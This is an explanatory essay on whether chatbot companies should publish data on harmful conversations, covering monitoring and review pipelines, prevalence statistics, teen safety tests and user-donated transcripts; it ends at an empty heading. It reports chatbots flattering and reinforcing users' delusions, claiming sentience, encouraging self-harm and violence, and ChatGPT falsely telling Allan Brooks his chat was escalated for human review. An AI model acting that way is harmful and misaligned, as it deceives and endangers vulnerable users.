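# Should AI developers publish data on harmful and borderline chatbot conversations?

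## What chatbot companies can see and what they could publish

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. People use large general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, for office work and homework. They also use them to talk about illnesses, debts and quarrels, and sometimes thoughts of suicide or of hurting somebody. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026). With that many users, even very rare kinds of conversation happen often, and the company that runs the chatbot has a record of them.

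Outsiders mostly cannot see what goes wrong in chatbot conversations, because those conversations are private. On social media, much of what goes wrong happens in public, where researchers can count it. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, Nicholas (2024) wrote that lawmakers were drafting rules for chatbots without data on how people used them, and called this a "use case information gap". Researchers can test chatbots for faults, but they cannot learn from such tests how often those faults occur in ordinary use. Companies could narrow the gap by publishing data on the conversations that go badly. People disagree about whether they should, what form the data should take and who should see it.

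### From message to flag to action

OpenAI has described in some detail what happens to a conversation after the user sends a message, though outsiders have few ways to check this. In an invented example, a user has lost his job at an insurance office. On Monday he asks the chatbot how to appeal against his dismissal. On Wednesday he asks when receptionists in office buildings usually go home. On Friday he says he is writing a short story about a sacked clerk who returns to confront his manager, and he asks for the scene in which the clerk gets past the front desk. The chatbot writes the scene but stays vague about how the clerk gets in.

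The company stores both sides of all three conversations in a chat log. ChatGPT conversations stay on file until the user deletes them, according to *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?* (2025), an unofficial user post on OpenAI's forum; the company may keep some logs longer for safety or legal reasons. The log comes with metadata, or information about the conversation. Nicholas lists the time of each message, the version of the system, refusals, breaches of the rules, whether the user asked for a second answer, and details of the user's account, device and location.

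Software then scans the text. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threat or no threat), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. A tool that finds a sign of trouble flags the conversation or the account. None of the invented user's messages contains a threat. Monday's would pass, and Wednesday's probably would too on its own. But OpenAI says it also looks for patterns within a long conversation and across several, because a message that seems harmless by itself can be part of something more worrying. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reported in October 2025 that the company also looks for patterns of behaviour, rather than single exchanges, to detect organised misuse such as scams and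 influence campaigns.

Suppose Friday's request raises a flag. A trained reviewer reads it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for a closer look, or find a breach of the rules, in which case OpenAI may ban the user, who can appeal. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a more thorough investigation with structured criteria. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it refers the case to the police, even if the user has not spelled out the target, means and time. Software is also beginning to act without waiting for a reviewer. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and that several such endings could lead to a pause of the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

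OpenAI handles conversations about suicide and self-harm differently. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company wrote that it was not referring such cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Since May 2026, adult users have been able to name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a small trained team reviews each case before any alert goes out and aims to finish in under an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but does not include the chat.

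In the invented case, the reviewer passes the file on for a second review, which finds a grievance and a short story but no credible threat. The account stays open, and the user never learns that anyone read his scene.

### Who already reads the chats

People other than safety reviewers also read chats. In September 2026 Cox reported, from leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' messages, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. The work, codenamed Project Lily, is meant to improve the answers, for example by making the chatbot less flattering, rather than to find dangerous chats. Constantin (2026) noted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors do not see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows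 earlier uses of the chatbot and where in the world the person may live. OpenAI first runs the text through a program called Privacy Filter, which removes personal information. OpenAI says this program can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. A company that used a similar tool to prepare chats for publication would face the same weakness, with far more people reading the chats.

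Other companies use human readers too. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews chats to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does so for users who have switched on the setting that allows this, and removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Contractors who read conversations with Meta's chatbot said they had seen phone numbers and email addresses, and two had seen selfies (Shibu, 2025, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*). Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects may have access to certain personal information under its published policies.

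Few users probably know this. One person who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. OpenAI says on a help page that it sends "select portions of content" to service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes", but a casual reader could easily miss this. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that an organisation that collects people's data must inform them before passing any of it on, even if the recipient could not identify them.

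Lawsuits can let even more people read users' conversations. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) publicly protested the newspaper's demand that OpenAI turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations for its lawsuit against the company.

The public can find little information about how all this works. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The technical documents contained little about how the companies protect individual users, and none of the four companies named on its website the person or office accountable for responsible conduct. Aaronson and Moreno searched in December 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI published its fuller descriptions of review and referral. Those descriptions explain the procedure but don't show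 how well it works.

### Harmful, borderline, and how to count them

A harmful interaction is a conversation in which the chatbot contributed to harm, or gave help or encouragement that its developer's rules forbid. Aaronson and Moreno describe one in which ChatGPT offered to help sixteen-year-old Adam Raine draft a suicide note. A borderline interaction shows warning signs or may break the rules, but has no confirmed harm. The insurance clerk's story is borderline because it is unclear what he intends and whether a vague scene about getting past a front desk breaks any rule. Interactions are also harder to classify when risk emerges only gradually, through subtle or changing cues, which is the subject of OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

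Four more terms describe how common such conversations are and how well a company finds them. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations in a week, and 100 of them involve a real plan to hurt someone. The software flags 400 conversations, including 80 of those 100.

- The denominator is the total against which a count must stand to give a rate: here, one million conversations.
- Prevalence is the share that has the feature in question: 100 in a million, or 0.01%.
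- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are what the flag indicates: 80 of 400, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the software flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.

A company that published only its flags would report 400 in a million, four times the true prevalence. An outsider can estimate the number of real cases by multiplying the flag count by precision and dividing by recall (400 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 100), but needs all three figures to do so. Precision is easier to obtain because reviewers already read the flagged conversations. To measure recall, somebody has to search for missed cases among the 999,600 conversations that the software didn't flag.

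Borderline cases make all of these figures less certain than they look. If 120 of the 400 flags fall on conversations like the clerk's, and the company decides to count those as correct, precision rises from 20% to 50% with no change to the software. Prevalence also depends on the unit counted. The clerk's week could count as one user, three conversations or one flagged message, so a prevalence figure means little until the company states which it counted.

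A count of referrals is hard to interpret without a denominator. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed "over 200" referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Rijo (2026) observed in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no number of users or conversations for comparison and no figure for any earlier quarter. Based on the 900 million users that Cox mentions, 200 referrals come to about one for every 4.5 million users. This rate still does not show how many flags reviewers dismissed or how many dangerous users nobody flagged.

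Outside tests can give limited evidence about recall. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by a branch of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that no alerts arrived. The trial was small, used testers playing a part, and measured alerts rather than flags. Only OpenAI can tell whether its software missed the chats or flagged them and a reviewer then decided against an alert.

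### Forms and audiences of disclosure

In 2024, when AI companies offered outsiders no information about how people used their products, Nicholas proposed three ways to supply it. In data donation, users give researchers their own chat histories through a download, a "share" option or a browser extension. This raises few privacy concerns, but people with the interest and skill to donate may not resemble other users. In a transparency report, the company analyses its own data and publishes summary statistics. The privacy risk is also small, but readers may be unable to see how the company reached its figures, and the company can shape the report to suit itself. With direct access, researchers study the logs or have the company run queries for them. This is the most informative option and the most dangerous to privacy, and competitors who obtained the logs could use the chatbot's answers to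 copy the product. Nicholas suggested data clean rooms (closed computing environments that let results out but not records) and differential privacy (random noise that hides any one person's contribution to a statistic), but doubted that they would always reduce the risk enough.

The division is still useful, though companies have since begun to release some information. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, and it has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not listed the measures the report will contain.

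Nicholas's three routes don't specify what is released or who receives it. A company can release counts and rates, anonymised examples or full logs to the public, vetted researchers, regulators or other companies. Some narrower channels already exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems, among other things, in a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published the same day, links to Lantern, a programme in which technology companies warn one another about accounts that endanger children.

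If the company published counts, the insurance clerk's week would appear as one flag, one review and one escalation, with no bans or referrals. If it published only referrals, his case would not appear at all. An anonymised example might take two lines: a user with a grievance against an employer asked about access to offices, then presented the request as fiction, and reviewers found no credible threat. A reader could learn from this roughly where the company draws its line, but not how many such cases there are or why the company chose to publish this one.

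The full log would show the exact words, the days between them and the chatbot's replies, so a reader could judge whether the scene gave any practical help. The replies are easily left out, though. According to Rijo, the lawyer of a Brazilian man whom police arrested after an OpenAI referral argues that the company handed over the man's queries without ChatGPT's replies. Even a complete log would not settle what the clerk intended. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email requesting an unpaid payment. The email could be for a phishing scam or for an awkward talk with an acquaintance about money, and the log would look the same. The clerk's log might also name the office and the date of his dismissal, which could be enough for a former colleague to recognise him. He could donate the log himself, but he would be unlikely to if he had really been planning an attack.

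The answer also depends on the audience. A regulator could ask for the reviewer's notes and check whether the company had followed its own criteria. Vetted researchers could read a random sample of unflagged conversations to find cases like this one that the software had missed, which is the most direct way to estimate its recall. Another chatbot company would have no use for the short story, but it could use a warning about the author in case he asked the same questions there. If he is only a writer, that warning would put him under suspicion on other companies' products as well.

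### The arguments in brief

Supporters of disclosure think pooled data could reveal a new kind of harm while it is still rare. They also want outsiders to be able to check companies' claims about their safeguards. If several companies published figures on the same basis, parents and regulators could compare their products.

Opponents reply that users wrote in private, and that a log can identify its author even after the name is removed. Detailed examples could teach wrongdoers how to word a request to avoid being flagged. A company that must publish a number has a motive to improve the number rather than the product, for instance by flagging fewer conversations. People who sue the company may also use what it publishes about harmful conversations as evidence. Readers may think a high count means the chatbot is dangerous when the company actually looked harder for harmful conversations.

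## OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. The estimates take up a few lines of *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post mostly about how much better GPT-5, then the chatbot's default model, responds to people in distress after an update. OpenAI gave the estimates as shares of users active in a given week, but readers had no good way to tell how accurate they were.

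### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI looked for signs of psychosis (a loss of touch with reality, often with delusions) and mania (a period of abnormally high mood and energy). It also looked for signs of suicidal planning or intent, and for what it calls emotional reliance, in which a user grows attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people, their own well-being or their obligations. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The third column below applies OpenAI's percentages to that total.

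| Sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. Depending on how much they overlap, between 1.2 million and 3 million people a week belong in at least one row.

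OpenAI's two figures on suicide, the share of users and the share of messages, measure different things. The share of users counts only people who gave explicit signs of a plan or an intention, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. For psychosis and mania the definitions match, so the two shares can be compared. On average, a user counted in that category sends about a seventh as many worrying messages in a week as an ordinary user sends messages of any kind. This estimate is rough because OpenAI rounded the share of messages to a single digit, 0.01%, and the true ratio could be anything from a fifteenth to nearly a quarter.

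The rest of the post covers the chatbot's replies in such conversations. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, and counts any response that does not fully comply with them as undesired. It then compared the updated GPT-5 with older models in three ways.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses in real conversations, against August's GPT-5 | Fall in clinicians' ratings, against the older GPT-4o | Compliant responses in an automated test, earlier and updated GPT-5 |
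|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

OpenAI's claim that undesired responses fell by 65% to 80% comes from the first column. The fall is relative, and OpenAI gave no starting rate. If 10% of responses to suicidal users had been undesired, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%, or 42,000 undesired responses a week if 1.2 million such users each received one response. If the starting rate had been 1%, the same fall would leave 0.35%, or 4,200 a week.

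The other two columns come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were hard. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, the share of responses that failed dropped from 73% to 8%, a relative fall of 89%, whereas clinicians found a fall of 39%. The two evaluations used different older models and different conversations, so their results don't contradict each other. OpenAI published all of these measures, but a company with several fair measures of the same improvement could choose to report only a flattering one.

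More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists among them rated more than 1,800 responses. They agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random. Random disagreement tends to make the difference between two models look smaller, so the updated model may have improved by more than the measured amount. The disagreement is a bigger problem for estimating the share of bad answers, because that share depends on which clinician rates them.

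### Why rare events are hard to count

Because so few users are in crisis, OpenAI's software can misclassify a very small share of all users and still produce a badly wrong estimate of the number in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

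If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a million users would include 700 who do. Software that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else would flag 630 of the 700 and 999 of the other 999,300. (These error rates are invented, as OpenAI gave none in the post.) That makes 1,629 flagged users, and only 39% of the flags would be right. The flagged share would be about 0.163%, more than double the true rate.

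It is possible to correct for this. Let p be the true prevalence, r the recall, f the false-positive rate (the share of unaffected users whom the software flags) and q the share of all users whom it flags. Flagged users are either affected people whom the software caught or unaffected people whom it flagged by mistake, so

q = rp + f(1 − p)

and therefore

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

With q at 0.163%, f at 0.1% and r at 90%, the formula gives back 0.07%, or 560,000 people. If the analyst instead assumes that f, the false-positive rate, is 0.15%, an error of one user in 2,000, the estimate falls to about 0.014%, or 115,000 people. At an assumed false-positive rate of 0.163%, the estimate would be zero.

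Mistakes about recall distort the estimate less. An analyst who thought the software found only 45% of cases, when it actually found 90%, would double the estimate to 0.14%. The mistake about f has a larger effect because the condition is rare, so the estimate depends on the difference between two very small, nearly equal numbers. If one user in ten were affected, the same mistake would only move the estimate from 10% to 9.95%.

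OpenAI's post did not say whether 0.07% was the raw share of users flagged or a corrected estimate. If it was the raw share, the false-positive rate must have been below 0.07%. But even a false-positive rate of 0.05%, with 90% recall, would mean a true prevalence of only about 0.02%, or 180,000 people. OpenAI called its figures "current best estimates" and warned that they might change materially as its definitions and methods developed.

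Measuring precision on a random sample of flags is more reliable than guessing f. Reviewers who checked 1,000 flagged users would find that about 39% of the flags were right, give or take 3 percentage points. Multiplying that by the flagged share gives 0.063% of users, which is a reasonable lower limit because it excludes the 70 missed cases among the 998,371 users with no flag. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain, on average, fewer than one of those cases. Reviewers could start with conversations that the software nearly flagged, but they would miss anyone whose distress it didn't detect at all.

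These estimates assume that reviewers can recognise a true case. OpenAI's category is "possible signs", and a user who writes that his neighbours are spying on him may be delusional, joking, writing a play or reporting something true.

### What a percentage leaves out

Even with perfect software, nobody could tell from these figures whether ChatGPT had made anyone worse. The suicide row counts a user who arrives in despair and leaves with a helpline number the same way as a user whose suicidal thoughts the chatbot encouraged. Many people in distress come to chatbots because they are already ill. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a Sentio University survey of 499 American adults with ongoing mental health conditions who had used language models. Almost half said they used chatbots for mental health support. A chatbot that helped such people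 might attract more of them, which would raise its prevalence figures.

OpenAI did not report in the post what happened to these users afterwards. It could have reported, for example, what share of the people who showed signs of mania one week still showed them the next, and whether that share was lower among those who talked to the updated model. These figures still wouldn't measure clinical outcomes, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest or died.

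The post also gives no trend. OpenAI warned that later measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones", because its tools keep changing. A company can reduce this problem by running its old and new software on the same week's conversations and publishing both results. Without a comparison like this, readers couldn't tell whether a fall from 0.15% to 0.10% meant that fewer users were suicidal or that the definition had become narrower.

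Within days of the post, Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, objected in a New York Times op-ed that the company had left out the historical figures that would show whether things had improved. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the op-ed as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler doubted that the problems had been mitigated and thought users deserved more than the company's word. He called the new statistics a small step and asked for regular reports on mental health risks, "perhaps quarterly", like those social media companies already publish on other safety matters.

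Adler's objection is fair on prevalence, because there is no earlier figure. It is only partly fair on the chatbot's replies, because OpenAI compared new models with old ones but gave no starting rate for real conversations. OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report would come out half as often as Adler wanted, but frequency matters less than whether each edition uses the same measures as the last.

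A trend in the number of people would also be misleading. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If the share with explicit signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, the number of such users would have grown from 1.2 million to 1.5 million in under a year, without any change in the chatbot or in how its users were feeling.

### Teenagers: the company's figures and outside tests

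Several of the figures OpenAI published over the following year were about teenagers. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* reported that nearly nine in ten teenage users turned to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a single week. Those categories cover most of what anyone does with a chatbot, and the figure would include a teenager who asked one homework question and then talked about self-harm all evening.

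In August, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teens with extra protections and parental controls. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places people in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI released its first report on teen use on October 7 with *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, a post that also announced a tool for planning college applications.

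Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% of them (fewer than 20,000 in every million) use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story. This average can hide the users parents worry about most. If 98 teenagers out of 100 spent 11 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other two spent three and a half hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes, but those two would account for more than a quarter of the total time.

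OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenage conversations that showed a reminder to take a break, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. The company presented this as a sign that its measures work, but many chats would have ended in that time anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to withhold it from a random group of users and compare the two groups.

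The same autumn, outsiders tested how ChatGPT handled suicide, self-harm and alerts to parents, which none of the figures that Reuters took from the report covers. The Youth AI Safety Institute, whose trial of the parental alerts appeared in the previous section, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT in all. It ran its tests in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the teen version came out. OpenAI's automated tests of GPT-5 also made a before-and-after comparison on a fixed set of prompts, but this one was done outside the company. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others got worse. The institute takes money from the AI industry, including makers of products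 it tests, but says that it alone controls what it publishes.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the trial's best-known result. Two in 450 doesn't measure recall, because not every prompt called for an alert and one alert could cover many messages. OpenAI disputed the finding on other grounds, telling Reuters that parent and teen accounts can take hours to link and that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. The testers replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI's records must show when each test account's link became active and when each test message was sent. Publishing those times, with the testers' consent, would settle the dispute over timing.

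The institute also registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of these accounts moved to the teen version over many days of testing. If OpenAI counted only users it had identified as teenagers, its averages for teenagers leave out every teenager who passes for an adult, and those who lie about their age to avoid limits may well be heavier users.

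In a second test, researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as children. The group judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reported in November. The share was 82% when the researchers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. The chatbot recommended ways to self-harm and wrote a goodbye letter for an imaginary 13-year-old, and parents almost never received a warning.

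The CCDH had run a similar exercise in 2025. According to its report *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, ChatGPT produced a suicide plan for one of three invented 13-year-olds within 65 minutes. The group also repeated its questions on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). Campaigners' figures need a consistent method as much as OpenAI's do, so the drop from more than half to 41% suggests progress only if the CCDH used the same questions and standard both times.

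The 41% and 0.15% figures measure different things. The CCDH chose dangerous questions and measured how often the answers were bad, while OpenAI measured what share of users have dangerous conversations. The number of people who get a bad answer depends on both how many ask dangerous questions and how often ChatGPT answers them badly. Outsiders can't estimate how many people ask, but they can estimate the failure rate with staged questions, though real teenagers may not write as researchers imagine. OpenAI can measure both from real conversations, but in October 2025 it published only the share of users who ask and the percentage by which failures had fallen.

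Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, lists the commitments behind the teen version, including a promise to "be transparent about how our systems should behave". That covers publishing the rules. But Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, the institute's parent charity, complained to Harrison Dupré that parents who read the announcements will believe the chatbot alerts them if their child is in trouble, and that they have no way to see that it often does not.

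### Are candid companies punished?

Companies have a reason to withhold such figures if the public and the courts turn against those who publish them. The reception of OpenAI's October 2025 post partly supports this. Two days later, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025), and the San Francisco television station ABC7 ran a similar headline. The total was calculated correctly, but OpenAI had written of "potential" planning or intent and had called the figure an initial estimate, and neither qualification appeared in the headlines.

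ABC7 News made a further error in the text, reporting that ChatGPT is trained to direct people to crisis helplines but that OpenAI "admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time". The number seems to come from the automated test on suicide and self-harm, in which 91% of responses complied with all of OpenAI's guidance. OpenAI had picked the test conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and warned in the same post that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. A reader who applied the 9% to 1.2 million people would conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal users a week, but nobody has measured how many it fails.

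EMARKETER, a market research firm, was more positive, writing that the safety updates "show progress", while Adler criticised OpenAI for publishing too little. The alarm over the published numbers and the complaints about those left out were bad publicity, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI would have been better off publishing nothing.

The lawsuits are even weaker evidence. The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, two months before the estimates came out. Oregon sued in November 2026, accusing the company of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. The CCDH says its 2025 research is helping the state's case, according to Newsroom America, but OpenAI could not have prevented that research by keeping its data private. The charge of misleading parents also concerns a lack of candour, since a company that advertises a safeguard without publishing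 how well it works is open to this charge when somebody else tests it.

Published figures can still hurt a company in court. An estimate that 1.2 million users a week may be planning suicide proves that the company knew about such users by a certain date. That could matter in a negligence case, even though the estimate doesn't show who caused the users' distress. The sums at stake are large. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, according to Geo News. But a company that publishes nothing still holds the data, and people who sue it can demand to see them, as the New York Times did with 20 million conversations.

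The fear of punishment is most reasonable for a company that looks hard for users in crisis. A second chatbot company in the invented example might have users who are just as likely to be in crisis, but software that finds only 45% of them and almost never flags anyone by mistake. It would flag about 0.03% of its users, against 0.163% at the first company. In a newspaper, the first company would look five times as dangerous because it finds twice as many of the people who need help and accepts some false alarms to do so. OpenAI describes this trade-off in its footnote, saying that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

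A company in that position would do better to publish more. If both companies published their recall and false-positive rates, a journalist could put them into the formula and find the same 0.07% for each. Someone would have to check those rates, because assuming a higher false-positive rate lowers the estimate, as the fivefold cut above shows, and a company could overstate its rate to look better. Legal protection like aviation's for people who report their own mistakes might also help, though it would not prevent bad headlines.

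## Transcripts that harmed users gave to researchers

When OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis, it released none of the conversations behind them. Several people who believed a chatbot had harmed them have given researchers their transcripts, which show how a crisis began, what the chatbot replied and what happened when the user asked for help. Researchers have used these transcripts in two detailed studies, one of a single man's conversations and the other of conversations from 19 people.

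### Allan Brooks's million words

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He spent about three weeks and more than 300 hours talking to ChatGPT about it. The chatbot told him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands, and it urged him to warn the US National Security Agency. Fortune's *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026) reports that Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and that it kept assuring him his beliefs were true. Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025) reports that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him escape the delusion.

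Brooks let Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, study the transcripts, which are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Adler published the results in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) on October 2, just over three weeks before OpenAI published its estimates. Some of the worst exchanges took place after Brooks had recovered his judgement. He told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, and it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked about the report's status a few hours later, ChatGPT answered that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

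None of this was true. ChatGPT couldn't request a human review or see whether OpenAI's software had flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he told Nolan that the replies were so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, reporting a "severe psychological impact" and offering his full transcripts. After some automated messages, he received a reply about how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. He objected that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked for someone on the safety or legal team. The next reply explained that chatbots sometimes make things up and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, attaching excerpts, and again nobody engaged with the details.

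Any count of harm that relies on complaints depends on how support staff classify them. If staff took Brooks's message for a question about settings, they could have recorded it as one, and a published total of complaints about psychological harm would have left him out.

Adler also tested whether software could have spotted the problem. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed classifiers for chatbot behaviour that can reinforce delusions, and OpenAI released them publicly. Adler ran them on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

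Landymore does not say how many messages Adler scored, but only a tiny sample would undermine the result. Even with 200 messages chosen at random, the margin of error on 85% would be about five percentage points. The lack of a figure for ordinary conversations is a bigger problem. If ChatGPT agreed just as unwaveringly with people planning a holiday, a score of 85% would reflect how ChatGPT behaves in general and would not have helped anyone pick out Brooks. Adler's claim that OpenAI had the tools to notice what was happening depends on that missing figure.

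Adler told Nolan that the signal from these classifiers "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". A user's transcript can't confirm this, because it contains the messages but not the flags. Only OpenAI knows whether its live systems flagged Brooks's conversation and whether a reviewer saw it. The company told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, but its statement did not address either question.

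### Nineteen users and 28 codes

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Mehta and colleagues studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and some had appeared in well-known news stories. The researchers found participants with help from Brooks and the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that collects chat logs from people who have had psychosis linked to AI.

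The 19 people supplied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, too many to read closely. The researchers therefore wrote descriptions of 28 kinds of message, called codes, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts or chatbots claiming to be conscious. A language model then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how strongly it fitted a code, using earlier messages for context. Scores above a cutoff counted as a match.

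The model detected delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and claims of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. About half of the participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One participant died by suicide.

After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, as they did after other messages at a similar point. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Returning affection may keep people talking, but someone who is growing attached to a chatbot is likely both to write romantic messages and to stay longer, so the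 conversations might have been just as long if the chatbot had declined the romance.

A second paper based on the same logs examined whether the user or the chatbot sustains a delusion. According to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, the researchers concluded that people can start a delusion in the moment, but the chatbot "acts as a flywheel" that keeps it going.

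The users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages and thoughts of violence against others in 82. The table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way within the next three messages. The rows overlap because the chatbot could respond in more than one way.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
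| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The chatbots encouraged violence twice as often as they discouraged it. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

The March 2026 version of the paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence: 17% in the main text and 33.3% in a chart caption. The authors' summary of the version published later that year gives 33.3% for encouraging violence and 16.7% for discouraging it. The 17% is therefore probably the rate of discouragement, rounded and mislabelled. Quoting it as the rate of encouragement understates the study's finding by about half.

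### What happened when people checked the flags

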